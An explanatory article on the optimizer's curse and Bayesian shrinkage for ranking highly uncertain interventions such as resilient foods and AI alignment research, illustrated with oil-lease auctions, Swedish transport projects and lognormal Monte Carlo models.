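# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian skepticism when ranking interventions under very wide uncertainty

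## What is being ranked and how the estimates are made

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than that estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, the practice of ranking alternatives by their calculated value. They proposed a remedy from Bayesian statistics, which combines new evidence with what one already had reason to believe, and described it as "disciplined skepticism". Charities and foundations face the same effect when they rank projects by estimated good per dollar, and it matters most where the estimates are roughest.

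Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give and two proposals to choose from. One would prepare food supplies for a catastrophe that blocks out the sun, and the other would pay for research on making advanced AI systems safe. The foundation's analysts value the first at 40 points per million dollars and the second at 60. A point is one millionth of humanity's long-term potential, so a grant that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million earns one point. These figures are invented, but funders face choices of this kind. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes an OpenAI Foundation program that covers defenses against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks as well as AI model safety, and that was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome from AI depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem,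 which the foundation now regards as one part of the work. However the foundation divides the money, its choice implies some view of what each part is worth per dollar.

### What the money buys

Resilience spending is money spent to help society survive and recover from a catastrophe. Much of the published analysis concerns food. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block sunlight for five to ten years, and the world stores about half a year's food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Money spent before the disaster pays for research, pilot plants and plans for scaling up production quickly. The *2025-2026 Organizational Strategy* of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters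 (ALLFED), a nonprofit, adds policy frameworks and advice to public agencies during a crisis. ALLFED also designs off-grid water supplies and transport that could work after infrastructure fails. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* examines preparation for solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks that could take down the power grid and, with it, most of industry.

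Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Older cost-effectiveness models call it AGI safety, after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Most of the money goes to researchers and the computing power they need. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a program at the AI company Anthropic that gives independent researchers funding, mentorship and computing resources. Its participants typically produce public research. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that bringing one more researcher into the field for a whole career costs $3 million to $10 million.

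Neither kind of spending has a record of results that could establish its value. A tuberculosis program can count cases, and researchers can compare villages that received a treatment with villages that did not, so the grantmaker Coefficient Giving describes its cost-effectiveness methods as most developed in global health and wellbeing. Researchers cannot run a similar comparison for resilient foods, because they cannot provide them to some civilizations and withhold them from others. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate the value of reducing risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential, rates randomized trials as "impossible" and natural experiments as "unlikely".

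The historical record helps less than one might hope. Between 1945 and 2022 there were 77 years without a full-scale nuclear war. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of such a quiet stretch would be about 46%; if the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 93%. So 77 peaceful years favor the lower figure by only two to one, although the two figures differ tenfold and the value of preparing for the war differs with them. (The percentages are a simple calculation that treats the years as independent.)

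Alignment research is hard to estimate for a different reason. One can count papers or test whether a new method makes current models behave better, but the value in points depends on whether the work lowers the chance of catastrophe from later, more capable systems. Claire Zabel pointed out in a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that AI changes faster than many areas of global health, so views of what is cost-effective need revising more often and each estimate is less useful.

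### Values, estimates and errors

An option's *true value* is the value that an unlimited analysis would assign to it. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* contrasts an analyst who has unlimited time, money and computing power with an executive who has three months and $50,000. If an unlimited analysis would give the alignment proposal 45 points per million dollars, that is its true value. True value is a modelling idea, and people rarely observe it. It also differs from what eventually happens. Preparations for a war that never comes may achieve nothing, but the decision to pay for them could still have had a true value of 40 points, because the war might have come.

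The *estimate* is the figure that a real, limited analysis produces, which is 60 points in the foundation's case. The *estimation error* is the estimate minus the true value, here 60 minus 45, or 15 points too high. Such errors can come from statistical noise, as in an experiment, or from other sources. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal includes wrong assumptions, bad guesses and arithmetic mistakes, and notes that replacing the calculation with a gut feeling introduces its own errors.

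An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average out to zero. Three teams that independently gave the alignment proposal 30, 50 and 55 points would have averaged 45, the true value, though each was wrong. Smith and Winkler call such estimates "conditionally unbiased" in an illustration that the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, where the estimates for an option with a given true value scatter around that value in a bell curve. "Conditionally" means that the estimates average to the true value when one holds that value fixed and repeats the estimating, which a funder with a single estimate cannot do.

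A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what one believes about an option's value before seeing its estimate. The foundation might think, from its experience of other grants meant to reduce catastrophic risk, that a proposal of this type is most likely worth around 20 points, with a 5% chance that it is worth less than 5 and a 5% chance that it is worth more than 80. The *90% range* of this prior is 5 to 80, the interval from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

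Ranges in this field are often far wider than that, so analysts describe them in *orders of magnitude*. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a range from 4 to 400 points spans two. An ordinary bell curve is a poor fit for such ranges because a curve centered on 40 and wide enough to reach 400 would also give a large probability to negative values. Analysts therefore tend to use the *lognormal distribution*, which describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution is symmetrical in factors rather than distances. In the foundation's prior, for example, 5 and 80 each differ from 20 by a factor of four.

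If *a* is the 5th percentile of a lognormal distribution and *b* the 95th, two formulas give its center:

- median = √(*a* × *b*)
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

The median is the value with half the probability on each side of it, and the mean is the average, or expected value. The two can differ greatly. Denkenberger and colleagues use a 90% range of 0.1% to 10% for the additional share of bad AI outcomes that doubling the total work on AGI safety would avert. The median of that distribution is 1%, but its mean is about 2.7%, which the paper rounds to 3%. The mean is higher because the distribution includes a small chance of a very large effect and no negative effects to offset it. The paper uses lognormal distributions for quantities that could not be negative, had no upper limit and spanned large ranges.

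### How a Monte Carlo model works

Nobody estimates "points per million dollars" directly. An analyst breaks the question into parts that are easier to think about, gives each part a distribution, and combines them by computer. A *Monte Carlo model* does the combining by repetition. The computer draws one value at random from each input distribution, works out the result, stores it, and starts again with fresh values. Two draws from a simplified model of food resilience might look like this, with invented inputs:

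| Input | One draw | Another draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe per year | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 10 |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 30% | 5% |
| Share of that loss which the preparation prevents | 20% | 10% |
| Cost | $80 million | $100 million |
| Result, in points per million dollars | 75 | 0.25 |

The result is the product of the first four inputs divided by the cost. An alignment model has the same form but different inputs, such as the size of the risk from AI, the share of that risk that further research would avert, the number of researchers already working on it and the cost of adding one.

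After thousands of draws, the stored results form a distribution, and the analyst can read off its mean and 90% range. With two options, the analyst can also compare them draw by draw and count how often one beats the other. This gives statements such as "there is an 80% probability that this option is more cost-effective". Denkenberger and colleagues ran up to 32,000 samples in seconds on a personal computer. They built the model in two separate programs, and the results agreed to within the noise expected from a finite number of draws.

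The agreement between the two programs is a check on the arithmetic and the sampling. It cannot reveal a bad input or a missing step, because both programs would contain the same mistake. Running a million draws instead of 32,000 would reduce the sampling error but would not correct that mistake.

### Two meanings of a wide range

Suppose the model gives the alignment proposal a median of 60 points and a 90% range of 10 to 360. A funder who wants to correct for error has to know which of two things that range means.

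A 90% range of 10 to 360 around an estimate of 60 could express the analyst's belief, after considering everything relevant, including how similar projects tend to turn out, that there is a 90% chance the true value lies in that range. Or it could describe the method's error, meaning that its estimates land within a factor of six of the true value nine times out of ten, and this one happened to be 60. Writing μ for the true value and V for the estimate, a belief distribution gives the probability of μ once V is known, while an error distribution gives the probability of V for a fixed μ. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler on why the direction matters: at the moment of decision "we know V but we do not know mu".

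If the range is a belief that already takes the prior into account, a funder who trusts the analyst can use it as it stands, and combining it with the prior again would discount the proposal twice. If the range describes errors, the funder still has to combine it with a prior, or the proposal won't be discounted at all. In an illustrative calculation with lognormal distributions throughout, the foundation's prior is centered on 20 points with a 90% range of 5 to 80, and Bayes' rule moves the center of the funder's belief to about 30 points, half of what the model gave.

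Published Monte Carlo models in this field produce belief distributions, or something close to them. People state what they believe about each input, and the computer calculates what those beliefs jointly imply. The beliefs may not include a sensible prior for the final result, because an analyst can think hard about each input without ever asking whether the result is believable.

The width of a stated range also does not show how large the error is. Denkenberger and colleagues asked how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. A survey of researchers on global catastrophes gave a mean of 42%, with a 90% range of 1% to 90%. Sandberg, a co-author, separately gave a mean of 7%, with a range of 5% to 10%. This narrower range reflects only greater confidence, and if the true figure is near the survey's mean, Sandberg's mean is too low by a factor of six.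 Denkenberger and colleagues warn that some of the largest uncertainties "exist outside of the model", chiefly the difficulty of predicting how any action affects the very long run.

Estimates alone don't show how large their errors are; measuring that requires many past estimates and the true values to compare them with. In titotal's toy model of charity evaluation, the true effects of different charities have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors have one of 50. An evaluator sees only the sum of each charity's true effect and error, and these sums have a standard deviation of about 112. If the two figures were swapped, the estimates would have the same spread, but most of the variation would be error instead of real differences between charities. Global health has at least some trials to help distinguish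 the two cases. For civilizational collapse and AI catastrophe, a funder has to rely on judgment to estimate the size of the errors, just as the analysts did for the inputs.

### Three ways to use the estimates

Ranking by expected value means funding the option whose distribution has the highest mean, however wide the distributions are. Shrinking toward a prior, which Smith and Winkler proposed, means moving each estimate toward the center of the prior, further when the estimate is noisier, and ranking the options by the adjusted figures. Cluster thinking means weighing the conclusions from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness model, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts this with sequence thinking, which follows one explicit chain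 of best guesses to its conclusion.

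## Why the option with the highest estimate is overestimated

When a funder picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimating method is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to rank first if the analyst happened to overestimate it. The average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value is called the *expected disappointment*.

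### The proof

Smith and Winkler proved that the expected disappointment cannot be negative when the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets the argument out in two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best"; they may or may not be the same option. With V for an estimate and μ for a true value,

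V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step replaces the chosen option's true value with that of the truly best option, which is at least as large. The second step replaces the chosen option's estimate with the truly best option's estimate, which is no larger. Neither step can increase the difference. The last expression is the estimation error on the truly best option, and that error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's error is always at least as large, so its average is at least zero.

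In the foundation's case, the alignment proposal won with an estimate of 60 points, but its true value was 45. Suppose the food proposal, which the analysts put at 40, was truly worth 50. The error on the chosen option is then +15 and the error on the best option is −10. The 25-point difference is the sum of the 5 points of true value the foundation lost by choosing the wrong proposal and the 20 points by which the winning estimate exceeded the other. Both parts are zero when the best option wins. The expected disappointment is therefore positive unless the best option is certain to get the highest estimate, in which case it is zero.

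The proof assumes only that the estimate for the truly best option is unbiased. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and they can be larger for some options than for others or depend on one another.

### Three worthless options

The size of the disappointment varies from case to case. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate for each is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A funder who looked at only one option would be right on average. But the highest of the three estimates is positive seven times out of eight, because it is negative only when all three are. It averages 0.85, so a funder who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

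For *n* such options, the chance that the highest estimate is below some level *v* is F(*v*)ⁿ, where F(*v*) is the chance that one estimate is below *v*. Averaging over that distribution gives the figures below. Smith and Winkler reported the figures for up to ten options, and the rest are calculated from the same formula. The last column applies the figures to a funder whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 20 points.

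| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | With errors of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 65 |

The disappointment is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation of the noise, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less.

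Conventional confidence intervals can also fail for an option that someone chose because its estimate was high, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out in *Inference on Winners*. They developed corrected estimates and intervals, and applied them to job-training programs ranked by their effect on earnings and to neighborhoods ranked by economic opportunity. In the equal-options example, a standard 95% interval around a single estimate contains the true value 95% of the time. By a simple calculation, the same interval around the highest of ten estimates contains it 78% of the time, and around the highest of a hundred, only 8%.

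### When the options really differ

Equal true values are the worst case, because all of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Smith and Winkler also worked out what happens when three options have true values a fixed distance apart, again with errors of one standard deviation. The figures in their 2006 paper were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) put right. Some of the differences are large:

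| Distance between neighboring options | Expected disappointment as first published | Corrected figure | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When options differ by one standard deviation, about the size of the typical error, nearly two thirds of the disappointment remains. The old numbers, which still circulate and appear in Ben-Haim's notes, wrongly make the problem seem to vanish at about that distance.

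With only two options there is an exact formula. Let the first option be truly better by *d*, let the errors be e₁ and e₂, and let D = e₁ − e₂ be the difference between them, with standard deviation *s*. The funder picks the first option whenever *d* + D is positive, which means whenever D is greater than −*d*. The winner's error is e₂ if the second option wins and e₂ + D if the first one does. Since e₂ averages zero, the expected disappointment is the average of a quantity that equals D when D is greater than −*d* and zero otherwise. If D follows a bell curve, this works out as

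expected disappointment = *s* × φ(*d*/*s*)

where φ(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, which is about 0.40 at the center. For two equally good options with independent errors of one standard deviation, *s* is √2 and the formula gives 0.56, as in the first table.

Suppose the errors on the foundation's two proposals are independent and each has a standard deviation of 20 points, so that *s* is about 28. If the proposals are truly equal, the foundation should expect the winner to fall short of its estimate by 11 points. If the true gap is 20 points, the expected shortfall is almost 9 points, and the foundation picks the worse proposal 24% of the time. At a gap of 40 points, the shortfall is about 4 points and the chance of a wrong pick is 8%. For a given gap, these results depend only on *s*, so they would be the same if one estimate were exact and the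 other had an error with a standard deviation of 28 points. The shortfall would then come entirely from the occasions when the noisy option wins.

### Errors that the options share

Estimates made by the same people with the same methods often err in the same direction. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project, which may all depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. In their illustration, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the funder then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

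The two-option formula covers intermediate cases through *s*. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, then

*s*² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

For two equally good proposals with errors of 20 points each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected disappointment from 11 points to 8. A correlation of −0.5, which could arise if the analysts mistakenly credited one proposal with some of the other's benefit, raises it to 14. A perfect correlation removes the disappointment, but only because the two errors are the same size. If a shared wrong assumption shifts one estimate by 10 points and the other by 40, *s* is still 30.

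A funder comparing food resilience with alignment research can't count on the errors in its two estimates to cancel much, because the two models share few uncertain inputs. Even where the errors cancel in the ranking, both estimates may be far too high.

An error that several judges share about the same option is a different problem. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models hiring panels, grant committees and similar systems as sets of evaluators with both lasting biases and random noise. If twelve evaluators' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random noise falls to 29% of one person's, so the panel looks much more precise than it is. A bias that raises every option's score equally cannot change which one wins, but a shared preference for a particular option can, and adding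 more like-minded reviewers won't correct that preference.

### An overstated value and a wrong choice

The proof shows that the value of the chosen option is overstated, but not that the funder should have chosen a different one. Whether the funder should have done so depends mainly on whether some estimates are noisier than others.

Take first the case in which all the options come from the same population and all the estimates are equally noisy. titotal ran the toy model of charity evaluation (standard deviations of 100 lives for true effects and 50 for errors) with 30 charities at a time. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%. Yet the charity with the top estimate was truly the best in a narrow majority of runs, and when it wasn't, it was usually in the top three. Arbuzov gives a formula for this situation:

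average overstatement = σ × √(1 − λ) × *m*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, *m* is the figure from the first table for the number of options, and λ is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. In titotal's model λ is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8, and the formula gives 46 lives, close to the simulated result.

When errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every option, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best pick. Bayesian correction would lower the highest estimates without changing their order. The overstatement can still lead to bad decisions if the foundation uses the estimate for something other than ranking. For example, it might compare the top option's 60 points with what it could achieve by keeping the money for a later year, or decide to double the program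 because of that number.

Lowering every estimate by the same amount is a poor way to correct the winner's overestimate. In further runs of the model, with the error spread raised to 200, the evaluator's estimates for every charity had to be about 350 lives too low on average before the winner's estimate came out right. An evaluator this pessimistic would underrate about 95% of charities. Lowering all the estimates equally also leaves the ranking unchanged.

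That is a serious limitation when the noise is unequal, because the ranking is then unreliable. In titotal's second simulation, 15 of the 30 charities were "grounded", with an error spread of 50, and 15 were "speculative", with an error spread of 200. True effects had the same average and spread in both groups. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and in most runs it was the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the speculative group and chose the grounded charity with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The calculated averages for the grounded charity with the highest estimate are an estimate of 194 lives and a true effect of 155. For the speculative charity with the highest estimate, they are 388 and 78.

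When the model is run with 30 charities of a single type, the charity with the highest estimate saves about 181 lives per million dollars if the error spread is 50 and about 85 if it is 200. A funder with $100 million and the noisier estimates could therefore spend up to $53 million on research that reduced the error spread to 50 and still save as many lives with the rest. Funders seldom have this option in practice, since nobody knows how to cut the error on an estimate for alignment research by three quarters at any price.

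All these results depend on the true effects of speculative options varying no more than those of grounded ones. If the speculative options' true effects had a spread of 400 and their errors a spread of 200, their estimates would be as reliable as the grounded group's, and a speculative option that ranked first would usually be the best one.

The problem gets worse if the funder doesn't know which estimates are the noisy ones, because a higher estimate can then imply a lower expected effect. If titotal's two types are mixed in equal numbers without labels, an estimate of 225 lives implies an expected true effect of about 86. An estimate of 340 implies only about 80, because a figure that high almost certainly comes from the speculative group. The expected effect doesn't pass 86 again until the estimate reaches about 420.

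Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study organizations, published a model with a similar result in 2012. *A normative theory of luck* describes it as a case in which success can be a negative indicator of merit. In some of the model's settings, early luck builds on itself and can overwhelm merit. The most extreme successes tend to come from those settings, so the top performers can be less able than those just below them. The same reasoning applies to a list of grant proposals if a few estimates come from a method that occasionally produces enormous numbers.

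The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck was drawn from a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck was drawn from a distribution with very long tails, the share rose at first and then fell almost to its starting level of 50%, because the firms that survived longest were mostly those with extraordinary luck.

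A one-step version of their model makes the reason clear. Give half the firms a skill of 1 and the other half a skill of 0, add luck, and keep those whose total exceeds a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Share of skilled firms, bell-curve luck | Share of skilled firms, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

These calculations are illustrative and use the same two distributions as the simulation. If luck follows a bell curve, one extra unit of skill makes an extreme total far more likely, but if luck has long tails, the extra skill hardly matters because luck alone can easily produce the same total. Denrell and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when firms drew new luck in every period, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests. A new, independent estimate of a leading proposal has the same advantage. Long tails in the *true*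 effects have the opposite influence, because exceptional options then differ from the rest by more than the errors can hide.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse

The optimizer's curse is most closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the term comes from a 1971 paper by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco. Arco had won every drilling lease it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat.

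In an auction of this type, many bidders estimate the value of one item that is worth about the same to all of them, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. In the optimizer's curse, one decision-maker estimates the values of many items. The mathematics of the highest estimate is much the same, but the consequences differ. An auction winner who overestimates a lease pays more for it and may lose money, while a foundation pays its $10 million regardless of the analysts' estimate. Bidders can also protect themselves by bidding well below their estimates, by an amount that depends on what they expect their rivals to do, whereas a funder ranking proposals has no rivals to consider.

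Oil leases are good evidence because a tract's production eventually shows what it was worth. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) studied 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the US government leased between 1954 and 1969. Companies made an average net profit of $1.63 million on each tract they won, in 1972 dollars. If they had won every tract they bid on at the price they offered, the average would have been $3.76 million. Profits on tracts in unexplored areas fell as the number of bidders rose, and became losses with seven or more bidders.

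These comparisons don't isolate the curse. Winning bids are higher than losing ones by definition, which reduces the profit on tracts won. The more valuable tracts also attracted more bidders, so they count several times in the average over all bids. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau note that companies may have lost money on tracts with many bidders because they did not know how many rivals they faced. Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on, so its estimates were too high before any selection took place.

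*Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) later dealt with the difference in prices by comparing tracts at the same level of bid. For each bid level, it compared the average value of all the tracts on which the twelve largest bidders in undrilled areas bid that amount with the average value of those they won. The tracts they won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where up to six large companies were potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more, in 1982 dollars. We would expect this gap if winning is a sign of having overestimated, although a similar gap could appear if the tracts were worth different amounts to different companies.

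Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for this. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of the eventual value of the tracts they won, and their average profits were about the same whether competition was strong or weak. Each company could learn from hundreds of bids, and drilling showed within a few years how wrong its estimates had been. People who estimate the value of preventing a global catastrophe get no such feedback.

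Walls reports in *Winner's curse* that in deepwater Gulf of Mexico sales since 2010, the winning bid on tracts with more than one bidder was on average more than double the next highest. This shows companies still disagree widely about what a tract is worth or how much to offer for it. Production figures would be needed to tell how often the winners overpaid.

### Roads, railways and cost overruns

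Project selection resembles grantmaking more closely, since one authority ranks many candidates. Transport projects often cost more and attract less traffic than planners forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that even if the forecasts for all candidates are unbiased, an authority that favors projects with good forecasts will build projects that disappoint on average. This refutes the argument by Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, that honest errors would scatter evenly around zero and the bias must therefore come from promoters who misrepresent their projects.

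To find out how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's national plan and treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost roughly 15% more than estimated, and their benefits were overestimated by about 15%. With errors of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. Average cost overruns in 21 studies of actual projects ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for overruns of the usual size. They note that this does not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

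Stricter selection made the bias worse. With errors of 40% and only one candidate in ten selected, costs exceeded estimates by almost 40%. Selection was still worthwhile, because even with large errors the chosen projects had much better true ratios than a random set. Eliasson and Fosgerau also state that a higher cutoff never lowers the average true payoff of the selected projects. This is true when errors follow a bell curve, but the firms with long-tailed luck show that it isn't true for every kind of error.

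Some governments respond to overruns by adding a standard percentage to every cost estimate. This makes the total budget more realistic, but if the number of projects stays the same, the same projects are chosen. Adjusting the estimates improves the selection only if planners know from experience that some classes of project overrun more than others and adjust each class accordingly.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also point out that projects on a public shortlist have usually survived earlier rounds in which someone dropped weaker-looking ideas based on rough figures. The foundation with two proposals may really have chosen from fifty, and the disappointment it should expect depends on how many candidates it or others discarded because their early estimates were low.

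Records of actual costs fit this account, though other causes clearly contribute. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 investments through successive Swedish national plans. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28% between the early and late planning stages, but by only about 7% from the final go-ahead to completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise. Planners chose projects when the estimates were roughest, and the government rarely cancelled them afterward, even when costs had risen sharply. Eliasson sees this early commitment as the main problem, because it also weakens the incentive to look for cheaper designs and gives landowners and municipalities more power to demand expensive changes.

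Oil companies have also overestimated production. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites a 2011 study of nearly 150 major projects, which delivered about 75% of the output that companies had forecast. This shortfall combines the effect of choosing projects with high forecasts and any optimism in the forecasts themselves. Separating the two would require knowing what the rejected projects would have produced.

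## How multiplying uncertain parameters spreads results over orders of magnitude

Errors of 30% or 50%, like those in the Swedish transport simulations, are small compared with the errors in estimates of catastrophic risk. A model of alignment research multiplies several quantities that nobody knows to within a factor of two or three, so its result can be wrong by a much larger factor, which we can estimate using logarithms.

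### Adding variances on a log scale

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When the factors are independent, the variance of that sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances. So if X = A × B × C, and σ is the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm,

σ²(X) = σ²(A) + σ²(B) + σ²(C)

Dividing by an uncertain factor subtracts its logarithm but still adds that logarithm's variance, so uncertainty about cost widens the range of results just as uncertainty about benefit does.

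Suppose a model multiplies six independent lognormal factors, each with a tenfold 90% range. The 90% range of the product is about 280-fold, or √6 (2.45) orders of magnitude. If each factor has a hundredfold range, the product's range is about 80,000-fold, or 4.9 orders of magnitude. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together overstates the range, because some factors usually come out high while others come out low. In the tenfold case, this method gives two figures a million times apart, but the product exceeds the higher figure in only about one draw in 36,000.

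The rule gives exact ranges when every factor is lognormal. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulas for this case that a risk assessor can work out on a desk calculator, without Monte Carlo runs. The rule is often a good approximation for other distributions too. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (titotal) points out that a product of many values with independent errors tends toward a lognormal distribution, whatever the distributions of the individual errors.

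*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses similar reasoning to explain why we might see no alien civilizations in a galaxy of so many stars. In its toy example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion, or 100 inhabited stars among 100 billion, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. When a computer draws the factors at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average number of inhabited stars across all draws is still 100, but by a simple calculation the median is about 9 and the 90% range runs from 0.03 to 470. That is a 17,000-fold range, compared with 19,000-fold under the addition rule.

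Because the rule adds squares, the widest factor can account for almost all of the product's spread. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about how often life begins on a suitable planet at 200 orders of magnitude or more, and the uncertainty about each other factor at slightly more than eight at most. Learning all the other factors exactly would narrow the product's range by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude out of 200.

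### A worked chain for alignment research

The alignment model that Denkenberger and colleagues adapted starts with the total risk of existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. It multiplies this by AI's share of the risk and by the share of bad outcomes that doubling all the work on AI safety would avert, then divides by the number of researchers in the field. The result is the average effect of each researcher added by doubling the field. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the work averts the same additional share, and the first new researcher achieves 1/ln 2, or about 1.4, times as much as the average one. Finally, the model multiplies by the number of people who eventually enter the field for each one added now, and divides by the cost of a career.

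The table converts each published range to a log standard deviation using the earlier formula for σ. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every input is independent and lognormal, although the paper uses other distributions for the first three.

| Input | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Log standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over 100 years | 2.3% to 38% | 17 | 0.85 | 18% |
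| AI's share of that risk | 6.4% to 58% | 9 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Researchers in the field when risky systems arrive | 90 to 1,000 | 11 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the work | 0.1% to 10% | 100 | 1.40 | 47% |
| People who eventually enter for each one added | 0.75 to 5 | 7 | 0.58 | 8% |
| Cost of a career | $3 million to $10 million | 3 | 0.37 | 3% |
| Result, in points per million dollars | 0.01 to 9 | 800 | 2.03 | 100% |

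Multiplying the medians gives about 1.7 points for a career that costs $5.5 million, or 0.3 points per million dollars. (The 60 points in the foundation's example was invented.) The published 90% range, converted to the same units, is 0.02 to 10 points, a 500-fold spread. Since the paper rounds both ends to one significant figure, the unrounded ratio could be from about 380 to 1,000.

Uncertainty about the effect of doubling the work accounts for almost half the variance. Learning the exact cost of a career would narrow the 800-fold range only to about 720-fold, while learning the exact effect of doubling the work would narrow it to about 130-fold. But nobody knows how to measure that effect before the dangerous systems exist. The sensitivity analysis by Denkenberger and colleagues doesn't show this because it covers only the food side of their comparison.

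Breaking a question into more steps doesn't necessarily narrow the answer. The paper also uses a direct estimate of the risk from AI, with a 90% range of 0.8% to 20%, or 25-fold. Multiplying total risk by AI's share gives a 35-fold range for the same quantity. The paper gives this two-step method two thirds of the weight because it requires more thought, which may well make the center of the range more accurate. But the extra step adds uncertainty, and using only the direct estimate would narrow the range for the whole chain from 800-fold to about 670-fold.

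### Why a wider input raises the expected value

Because a lognormal distribution's mean is exp(σ²/2) times its median, the gap between the two grows quickly as the distribution gets wider:

| 90% range | Mean ÷ median | Share of draws below the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.3 | 64% | 17% |
| Hundredfold | 2.7 | 76% | 40% |
| Thousandfold | 9 | 85% | 68% |
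| Ten-thousandfold | 50 | 92% | 88% |

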